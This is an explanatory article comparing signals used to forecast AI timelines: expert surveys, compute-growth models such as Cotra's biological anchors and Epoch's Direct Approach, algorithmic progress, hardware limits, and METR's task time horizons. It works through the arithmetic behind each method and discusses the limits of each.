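# Signals used to forecast AI timelines: compute, investment, expert surveys and prediction markets compared

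## What a timeline forecast predicts and how a signal can be judged

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually matching or exceeding people at most work. Forecasters infer the date from signals: growth in the computing power used to train AI models, the length of the tasks those models can complete, spending on data centres, interest rates and share prices, surveys of AI researchers, panels of forecasters whose past predictions have been scored, and prediction markets. Most stated forecasts have moved earlier since 2020, though they still differ by decades. Comparing only the years can mislead, because two forecasts may give the same year for different events, or give different years and still be compatible.

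### A distribution and its early tail

A timeline is most useful as a probability distribution over years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Respondents estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A planner who prepares for one-in-ten events needs the earlier date, which the median alone doesn't provide.

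How the team combined the forecasts affects what the 10% means. Each participant gave three probabilities, each paired with a year. The team fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The average would be 10% if every participant said 10%, but also if a tenth were certain and the rest saw no chance. The individual curves in this survey varied widely, so the combined probability for early years partly reflects disagreement between researchers. The forecast is also conditional, because respondents had to assume that scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption.

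Bare dates are even harder to interpret. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) points out that one person may "predict" the year in which human-level AI becomes more likely than not, while another means the year in which it becomes almost certain. The newest round of AI Impacts' survey, presented in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, has a median of 2042 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), according to a Hungarian press account, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Nobody can work out from that number the year by which HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving, because a narrow distribution and a very wide one can have the same median.

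### Capability, deployment and economic change

A forecast must also specify the event its probability refers to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, April 2026), a review from the American research organisation RAND, distinguishes three kinds of event. A capability exists once some system can do the task in question, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people use that capability in ordinary products and work. Transformation begins when productivity, employment or national security measurably change.

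The gaps between these events can be long. Research cited by Sarma and colleagues found that productivity in American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. They also argue that the gaps may be shorter for AI, because companies can distribute software through the cloud almost at once (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own introduction.

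Sarma and colleagues give the example of an AI researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs until 2045. AGI here means artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most or all cognitive work about as well as people. Suppose a laboratory builds such a system in 2029, but legal disputes delay its general release, customers then spend years reorganising their work around it, and employment barely changes before 2045. The two forecasters would both be right, and they seem to disagree only if a reader treats both years as dates for the same event.

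Economists can expect substantial AI progress and still forecast a small effect on jobs. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, several universities and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting panels, surveyed 69 economists. On average, the economists gave a 47% chance to "moderate" AI progress by 2030, in which systems run research laboratories semi-autonomously and finish complex projects under oversight. They gave another 14% to "rapid" progress, in which AI does years of research in days. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI Never* reports that the median economist nevertheless expected labour-force participation to fall by only 1.6% over five years. In the rapid scenario, they expected it to drop from about 61.9% to 59.3% by 2030. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) adds that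 economic growth in the fastest scenarios could reach levels not seen since the Second World War. These economists' labour forecasts therefore depend heavily on which capabilities arrive, and a small median effect on jobs is poor evidence that they expect little from the technology.

Forecasters can disagree even when they are predicting the same event. Sarma and colleagues note that people in the same organisation, with the same data and the same definition, still reach very different timelines.

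### The targets

Four targets recur in the forecasts.

| Target | What has to be true | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | AI can do most or all cognitive work about as well as people; each source sets its own bar | Capability |
| HLMI | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Capability |
| Full automation of labour (FAOL) | For any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people | Capability |
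| Transformative AI | AI causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution | Transformation |

AGI is the loosest of these terms. Sarma and colleagues use it for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level, which they liken to the wording in OpenAI's charter. Other definitions are easy enough to meet that some researchers think AI already meets them. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026 and described AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian account of the poll, 22.3% answered that AGI already exists. The poll is too small to read much into the percentage, but it still shows why "AGI by 2030" means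 little unless the forecaster defines AGI.

HLMI is much stricter, since it covers every task except those in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and adds a condition on cost. Grace and colleagues worded FAOL in nearly the same way but asked about occupations. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so FAOL should arrive with HLMI or soon after, yet respondents placed it decades later. Sarma and colleagues write that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, but deployment does not explain the gap, because the survey's instruction for both targets was "Think feasibility, not adoption."

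Unlike high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), transformative AI is defined by its effects. Sarma and colleagues trace the term to Holden Karnofsky in 2016 and report that later forecasters often turned it into a measurable threshold, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. If a laboratory built HLMI but never deployed it, that system would not count as transformative. AI could also transform an economy while failing at some of the tasks that HLMI includes.

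### Five tests for a signal

Five questions apply to every signal, whether it is a price, a trend or a stated opinion:

1. Does it measure the thing wanted?
2. Has it been right on questions already settled?
3. Does it move early, or only after the news?
4. Do the people who produce it gain from a particular answer?
5. Is it independent of the other signals?

Few signals measure AGI directly. Training compute counts arithmetic operations, and spending on data centres shows how much companies will stake on future demand. To get a date from either, a forecaster has to assume how the input relates to AI ability, and much of the uncertainty lies in that relationship. Opinions about AGI timelines can also refer to different things. AI Impacts describes two researchers who were interviewed about human-level AI. Pei Wang took the term to mean a machine that processes information on roughly the same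 principles as a person, whatever its actual abilities. Nils Nilsson changed the question to when AI could do about 80% of human jobs. A short questionnaire would have averaged their answers despite this difference.

A record on settled questions needs a way of keeping score. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 30%, about 30% occur. The Brier score puts a number on a single forecast. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 30% for an event that happens scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, and a forecast of 80% for the same event scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Lower is better. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and someone who always answers 50%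 gets 0.25. (Some authors add the squared errors for both possible outcomes, which doubles all these figures.)

The Brier score, on which lower is better, rewards honest answers. A person who believes that an event has a 30% chance can expect a score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21 by reporting that belief, and 0.25 by reporting either 10% or 50%. The score also rewards the ability to tell events apart, which calibration does not measure. If three in ten events of some kind happen, a forecaster who answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish the events that will happen from those that won't. That forecaster averages 0.21, while one who gives 90% to the events that happen and 10% to those that do not averages 0.01.

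No signal has such a record on AGI itself. AGI has not arrived by any of the stricter definitions, and most older predictions were informal, with vague targets that nobody tracked. We will learn little from the probabilities given to early dates, even once those dates pass. If 2027 ends without HLMI, the surveyed researchers' 10% will score 0.01 and a sceptic's 1% will score 0.0001. A difference that small on one question cannot show who reasons better.

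Accuracy has therefore been measured only on nearer questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a panel of experts' forecasts of how well the best AI system would do on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% accuracy in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one quarter's set of problems. The median forecast was much too cautious, but this doesn't show how many years to subtract from the same experts' AGI forecasts, because nobody knows how progress on programming problems translates into progress on everything else.

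A signal can also be accurate but too late to help. The median date for HLMI in the AI Impacts surveys moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT launched. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, concludes that the researchers were as surprised as everyone else. Slow publication adds to the delay. Answers that researchers gave in December 2024 came out in September 2026. Prediction markets react to a model release faster than surveys do, but a signal gives early warning only if it moves before the release.

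Incentives are clearest among the heads of AI companies, who raise money on the promise of what they are building. According to a review by 80,000 Hours, they expected AGI within two to five years as of early 2025. Their forecasts are still worth considering because they see the next generation of systems first and, according to the same review, were among the most accurate about recent progress, though still too optimistic. Selection can also bias forecasts from people with nothing to gain, because those who expect much of AI are more likely to make it their career. AI Impacts guessed in 2015 that drawing forecasts from groups selected for optimism moves the median earlier by around two decades. Applying that correction to today's survey median of 2042 would more than double the remaining wait, which is a large change to base on an old guess.

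Two signals are independent to the extent that they could be wrong for different reasons. Suppose each of three methods has a one-in-five chance of shifting towards earlier dates for a bad reason. If those reasons are unrelated, the chance that all three do so is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, so their agreement would be strong evidence that something real had changed. If all three rely on the same misleading chart, the chance stays at 0.2.

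In their first key finding, Sarma and colleagues report that expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates. They call these approaches "independent" and argue that the consistent shift strengthens the signal, though they add that every method has significant limitations. Whether the finding holds depends on the inputs each method uses.

Their figures also need checking, because they disclose that language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) did the primary drafting and that human reviewers had to remove wrong and non-existent citations. The survey medians they quote match those of Grace and colleagues, but other details are less reliable. In one passage they give the 2023 survey a looser definition of HLMI, covering "most human professions", which comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. They say that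 question wording shifts forecasts by ten to 15 years, but the gap in 2023 was 17 years. Respondents who named a year for a given probability put even odds on HLMI 17 years out, while the answers of those who named a probability for a given year implied 34 years. They also cite an analysis of 95 old predictions that found experts indistinguishable from non-experts, although AI Impacts had already marked that result as doubtful because of errors in the analysis.

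## Forecasts from the growth of training compute

Training compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), has grown steadily enough since about 2010 that forecasters can extrapolate it a few years ahead. To forecast when AI will reach a given level of ability, they also need to estimate how much compute that level requires. Nobody can measure this before such a system exists, and estimates differ by many orders of magnitude.

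### The measured series

Most of these forecasts use data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. The public database behind its *AI scaling* covers more than 3,700 models, the oldest from 1950. Training compute has grown 4.4x a year since 2010, and Epoch AI attributes most of the growth to higher spending. Training compute for the largest language models has grown a little faster, at 5x a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. At that rate it doubles every 5.2 months, and it has grown by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020.

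Epoch also estimates that training costs rise about 3.5x a year and that, since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. Multiplying the two gives compute growth of 5.2x a year, close to the measured rate. On a logarithmic scale, roughly three-quarters of that growth comes from higher spending and one quarter from better chips, so extrapolating training compute mostly means extrapolating budgets.

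Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the growth rate of training compute is 4x to 6x a year. Over five years, 4x a year compounds to about 1,000x and 6x to about 7,800x. At 5x a year, compute would grow by that nearly eightfold difference in only about 15 months.

A bigger problem is that the series has the fewest reliable data points for the most recent models, which matter most to a forecaster. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the training compute of their 2026 models. The largest training run known to Epoch is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and xAI released that model in July 2025.

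### Scaling laws

A scaling law is an equation, fitted to many training runs, that relates the size of a run to the model's error. Epoch's forecasting work uses one that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated in 2022:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here L is the model's average error when it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable values, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A and B are constants. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.

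Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of model parameters (N) times the number of training tokens (D). If a developer increases both tenfold, compute rises a hundredfold, the error term that depends on N shrinks to 46% of its former size, and the term that depends on D shrinks to 52%. So it takes about a hundred times as much compute to halve the part of the error that training can remove.

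Developers can use the equation to estimate L before they start a run. But L only measures how well the model predicts text, so they can't use the equation to estimate how well the model will debug a program or manage a project. Forecasters who want to predict when AI will do human-level work have to connect compute to ability in some other way.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, released a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. She forecast the arrival of transformative AI (TAI) in the form of a single model that developers could run in many copies. According to Epoch AI's 2022 guide to the report, Cotra first asked how much compute such a model would need with 2020 algorithms, and then when a developer could afford it.

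The human brain is proof that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra used it to estimate how much compute it would take to train a general AI. Because the compute that "trained" the brain could be counted over one person's childhood or over all of evolution, she made six estimates and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | Where the requirement comes from | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
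| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network with the brain's processing power, learning from tasks of up to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The brain's processing power, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | As for the short horizon, with tasks of 1,000 to 1 million seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
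| Neural network, long horizon | As for the short horizon, with tasks of 1 million to 1 billion seconds | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10% covered the possibility that every anchor was far too low.

The "horizon" in three of these anchors is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. For a model that answers true-or-false questions, one sentence may be enough. For a model that plans research, it might take the equivalent of months of work, so learning from each change requires far more compute. Cotra measured the horizon in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. She had no way to calculate the right horizon and named it as her largest source of uncertainty.

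The other anchors also needed a good deal of judgement. For evolution, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm. For the lifetime anchor, a direct calculation gave about 10²⁷ FLOP. She thought this was too low because engineered systems are usually less efficient than natural ones, and because a requirement that small would have meant a substantial chance that a model on the scale of AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, was already transformative.

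Cotra then projected what developers could afford:

- **Algorithms:** researchers would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit.
- **Hardware:** the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years or so and level off after falling a millionfold.
- **Spending:** after a rapid increase up to 2025, the largest training budgets would double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

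Combining the requirement with these projections gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### Cotra's revision and the missed input

Two years later, Cotra moved her own median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially in science. Her most important reason for the change was that by 2022 she thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could then automate the rest. AI research also seemed easier to learn from short tasks, so she gave more weight to the anchors that required less training compute.

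She had three other reasons for the ten-year shift. A dollar bought nearly ten times as much compute in 2020 as she had estimated. Commercial success might attract more research money than her trend lines allowed for. And deep learning had not stalled between 2020 and 2022, as it might have. But part of the shift came from a change in what she was forecasting, so its size overstates how much the evidence had changed.

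Neither forecast allowed for how quickly algorithms would improve. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) reviews the 2020 report using John Crox's comparison of its inputs with Epoch's later data. Cotra came close on spending and the price of computation, but she assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. The later figure was about 200%, or a tripling.

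Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress relied mainly on one study of image recognition. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had found that a 2019 model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to match its performance, which means the compute required halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate because she reasoned that researchers make faster progress on a narrow test they can optimise directly than on a broad goal. Later research suggested the opposite adjustment, finding that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like AlexNet's, where researchers have already found most of the gains. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of her forecast.

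Cotra's trends for the years after 2025 imply that effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) grows about 2.5x a year. At that rate, it takes about 20 years to grow by eight orders of magnitude. If algorithms triple in efficiency each year and the other trends stay the same, it takes less than 11. In 2023, Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model that added AI's own contribution to research, and got a median of 2043. When Crox made a similar correction to that model using Epoch's figures, the median moved to 2030.

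The report's range should have been wide enough to allow for such a mistake, but it gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's typical estimate. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had criticised Cotra for using single values for algorithmic progress and hardware prices rather than ranges. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent teams routinely run this kind of check on compute-based models. The central estimates of these models now fall in the 2030s.

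### The Direct Approach

Epoch researchers developed a second way to estimate the requirement, which needs no assumptions about the brain. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) starts from the scaling law. If a trained judge cannot tell a model's scientific papers from a human expert's, the model can presumably do much of the expert's work. The task is then to estimate how small the model's error must be before the judge can no longer tell the papers apart.

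In the scaling law, L − E, the avoidable part of the error, measures how far the language model's predictions depart from human writing. It also equals the average amount of evidence each token gives an ideal judge trying to tell the model's text from a human's. As L − E shrinks, the judge has to read more text to decide. In an interactive version of the forecasting model, Epoch AI assumes that human judges need about 53 times as many tokens as an ideal judge. A typical scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens, so if a human judge must read the whole paper to spot the machine, an ideal judge would need about 105 tokens. A forecaster can use a figure like this to calculate the required error, and then the compute needed to reach it.

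The result is a soft upper bound, because an AI system might do excellent science without imitating a scientist's prose. Epoch therefore reduced its estimates by multiplying each requirement's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP, in orders of magnitude, by five-sevenths, so 10³² became 10³⁰. It then simulated the growth of spending, chips and algorithms many times and counted the runs in which effective compute passed the requirement.

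Transformative AI arrived by 2030 in 57% of Epoch's simulations and by 2050 in 85%, with a median arrival year of 2029. Cotra's model had given an 8% chance of arrival by 2030. Both forecasts compare a compute requirement with projections of the same three inputs, but Epoch used a different requirement and assumed faster algorithmic progress, with a starting estimate of about 2.5x a year.

The Direct Approach avoids relying on the uncertain link between brains and computers, but it depends on another uncertain link, between how well a model imitates human text and what it can do. Epoch polled its own staff to set the values for the length of text and the slowness of human judges, and described the second as perhaps the most subjective number in the model. It also warned readers not to take the output as its researchers' overall view. The model's median of 2029 is therefore the result of a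 particular set of assumptions, some of them close to guesses.

### What drives the date

The arithmetic behind both models is simple enough to do by hand. Let C be the compute of the largest run today and R the requirement, stated in terms of today's algorithms. If compute grows by a factor g each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor a, then:

years until the requirement is met = log(R/C) ÷ log(g × a)

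A forecast can start from the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4. With training compute growing 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x, effective compute grows 15x a year.

| Requirement (FLOP) | Compute growth | Algorithmic progress | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 5x | 3x | 2.8 |
| 10³⁵ | 5x | 3x | 7.1 |
| 10³⁰ | 2x | 3x | 4.2 |
| 10³⁵ | 2x | 3x | 10.7 |

Raising the compute requirement a hundred-thousandfold adds a little over four years to the forecast if compute grows at the faster rate of 5x. Slowing that growth to 2x adds about three and a half years if the requirement is high, but less than a year and a half if it is low.

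The compute requirement is by far the most uncertain input. Cotra's central estimates run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹, a range of 13 orders of magnitude. If training compute grew 15x a year, developers would cross that range in 11 years. At the 2.5x a year implied by her own trends, they would need 33 years. Disagreement about the requirement therefore accounts for most of the spread in these forecasts, and slower growth widens that spread.

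According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's median barely changes if only the most plausible brain-based anchor is kept, because the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel out. Her median was too late mainly because she underestimated growth. A forecaster who is unsure how much compute is needed can still get a stable median by averaging many guesses, but that stability doesn't mean the guesses are good.

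### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 3x to 60x a year. At 60x, with training compute still growing 5x a year, the requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP would be 3.4 years away.

Much of the difference comes from what researchers compare. Epoch AI defines an innovation's efficiency gain as the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Researchers can estimate this gain by tracking the most efficient models over time, or by taking a model that has just reached a new level of ability and measuring how much less compute later models need to match it. The second method can give a much higher figure, because the first model to reach a new level may have used compute inefficiently. Critics of the 60x estimate say it depends heavily on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up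 for inefficient methods with a lot of compute. The estimate is a poor guide to how quickly the leading developers advance, though it may fairly describe how quickly others catch up.

Another difficulty is that algorithmic progress may itself depend on compute. University of Chicago researchers, writing for Epoch AI, reviewed past innovations and ran some small experiments. They report that the largest advances could not simply be scaled up from small versions, because developing and validating them took large amounts of compute. If that is right, a company that stops adding chips will also find better algorithms more slowly.

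A standard model from growth economics shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that efficiency A improves at a rate that depends on X, the compute available for experiments, and that each further improvement is harder to find:

growth rate of A = k × X^λ ÷ A^β

For A to keep growing at a constant rate, the numerator and denominator must grow equally fast, so in the long run A's growth rate is λ/β times that of X. If compute growth drops from 5x to 2x a year, the logarithm of the growth factor falls to 43% of its former value, and algorithmic progress eventually falls in proportion, from 3x to about 1.6x a year. The wait for 10³⁵ FLOP then becomes about 16 years instead of the table's 10.7. Algorithmic progress wouldn't slow immediately, so the actual wait would be somewhat shorter. The calculation also leaves out any increase in research labour, including work done by AI systems, which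 could partly offset the slower growth in compute.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

Until about 2024, most training compute went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers have since greatly increased the compute used for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. They also let models "reason" at length before answering, which uses compute at inference, when the finished model is running.

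GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier after an exceptionally large pretraining run. According to *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, GPT-5 was built on a pretrained model that was probably not much better than earlier ones. This suggests that OpenAI expected a better return from reinforcement learning than from more pretraining. Reinforcement learning still used comparatively little compute at the time, so adding more of it to a smaller pretrained model could produce a better system with less total compute.

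Training compute alone can be a misleading measure of progress. GPT-5 used less of it than its predecessor but performed better on benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The growth of training compute did not speed up by a similar proportion.

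Some of this acceleration may be temporary. A company can expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it is a small share of the budget, but once its share matches pretraining's, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. Inference may have more room to grow. According to a summary by Jason Li in Epoch AI's *Publications* list, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6x. Training compute is still a reasonable measure of what developers invest in a model, but it no longer captures all the compute that goes into an answer well.

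### Limits before 2030

Epoch writes that the main trends "appear set to continue through 2030", though several of its estimates suggest that growth in training compute will slow before then.

The length of training runs is likely to reach a limit first. It has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, and Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. On the current trend, developers will reach that limit around 2027. If everything else kept growing at the same pace, training compute would then rise about 3.6x a year. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once, perhaps spread over several sites.

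Chip supply also limits growth in training compute. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. A company whose compute grows faster than that must be taking a larger share of the total. If a company had a tenth of the world's AI compute and grew 5x a year while the total grew 2.5x, its share would double annually and reach 100% in a little over three years. Epoch AI expects Anthropic and OpenAI to keep growing faster than the total in 2026, but thinks the leading companies may hold a much larger share within a few years. After that, their growth would depend more directly on total chip production.

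Data centres give a more concrete check. The largest known one, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that Epoch uses as its unit. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and we can reasonably assume that a training run achieves 40% of that. If training compute has grown 5x a year since Grok 4, the largest run in November 2026 would need about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which Colossus 2 could supply in about 12 weeks. On the same trend, the largest run in January 2028 would need nearly 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Meta's planned Hyperion site, which Epoch expects to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by then, would take more than seven months to supply that. After another year of 5x growth, the largest run would far exceed the nine-month limit unless developers had a much larger site or trained across several.

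The largest such sites need nearly a gigawatt of electricity, enough for about a million American homes, and a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Most of the capacity for 2028 must therefore already be under construction or well advanced in planning. Memory is also a constraint, because a chip sits idle when data reaches it too slowly. For this reason, Epoch's newer index of inference hardware accounts for memory and the connections between chips. A shortage of either could slow AI progress without affecting a count of theoretical FLOP.

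Money is the least predictable limit on compute growth. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI brings in revenue that pays for more compute. But capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so another few years of growth at this pace would require a major change in the economy.

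If training compute eventually grows only as fast as chip production, at 2.5x a year, the wait for 10³⁵ FLOP in the worked example becomes 9.5 years. That assumes algorithms still improve 3x a year. If their progress slows in proportion to compute growth, the wait is about 12 years. A requirement of 10³⁰ FLOP would still be met in four or five years, so limits on compute growth matter most to people who expect AGI to need a great deal of compute.

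### Whether more compute brings the missing abilities

All of these calculations assume that some amount of compute would be enough. Sceptics doubt this because present models learn very little from experience once their training ends. A new employee can remember a correction from the first week and build on it for months, while a model usually needs the same instruction again. On this view, models trained with more compute would be better but still lack something essential, so no value of R is correct for current methods.

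The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to Cotra's model for a different reason. He expected researchers to discover a new approach that would make calculations based on existing methods irrelevant and bring AI sooner. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that by 2026 no such approach had appeared, the scaling laws had mostly held, and progress could still be measured in effective compute.

Progress since 2024 supports sceptics less than they might have expected. Reasoning was one of the abilities that language models seemed to lack, and scores on the capabilities index rose more than twice as fast once developers began training for it. This shows that an apparent gap can close quickly when researchers have plenty of compute to try new methods. But the gain came from a new way of using compute, so it isn't evidence that larger pretraining runs would have been enough.

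High scores also still overstate how well the models do real work. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a test of six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top its capabilities index. One round of tests can't show whether the models are missing something, as sceptics think, or need a few more years of the same progress.

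Some forecasters have responded by estimating the compute requirement from what models can already do. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning a system so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its forecasting model still expresses the requirement as effective compute, but estimates how much is needed from the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete.

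## Forecasts from the length of tasks AI can complete

The AI Futures Project's data on coding tasks come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. The best models' horizon has grown from about two seconds in 2019 to at least 16 hours in 2026, and forecasters extend the trend to tasks that take people months or years. Unlike training compute, the time horizon measures what models can do, though mostly in software, and METR's tasks are now nearly too easy to measure the newest models.

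### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One eight-hour task is to achieve a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies. Software scores every result without human judgment.

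The researchers timed professionals with about five years' experience on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow person. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the length instead. Each AI model attempted every task about eight times, using software that let it run commands and read the results.

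The team fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log h − log t)))

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time t. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

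If h is two hours and β is 0.86, the model should complete half of two-hour tasks, 80% of 24-minute tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. That fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is typical of the models in the 2025 data.

Finally, the team plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in this slope than in any single model's horizon. If METR picked tasks that are easy for AI, every model's estimated horizon would be too long, which would raise the line without making it steeper.

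A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and models usually finish them much faster. The even chance of success is an average across such tasks, so a model may do much better or worse on a particular one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

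### Readings from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It then measured 14 models again.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
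| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | Very wide |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

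The value for Opus 4.6, unlike those in the earlier rows, includes METR's March 2026 correction, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR had added no later model by mid-August.

The original trend underestimated progress over its first year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of one hour, and at one doubling every 207 days, the best model released a year later would have had a horizon of a little over three hours. METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and about seven when it excluded tasks that are publicly available online.

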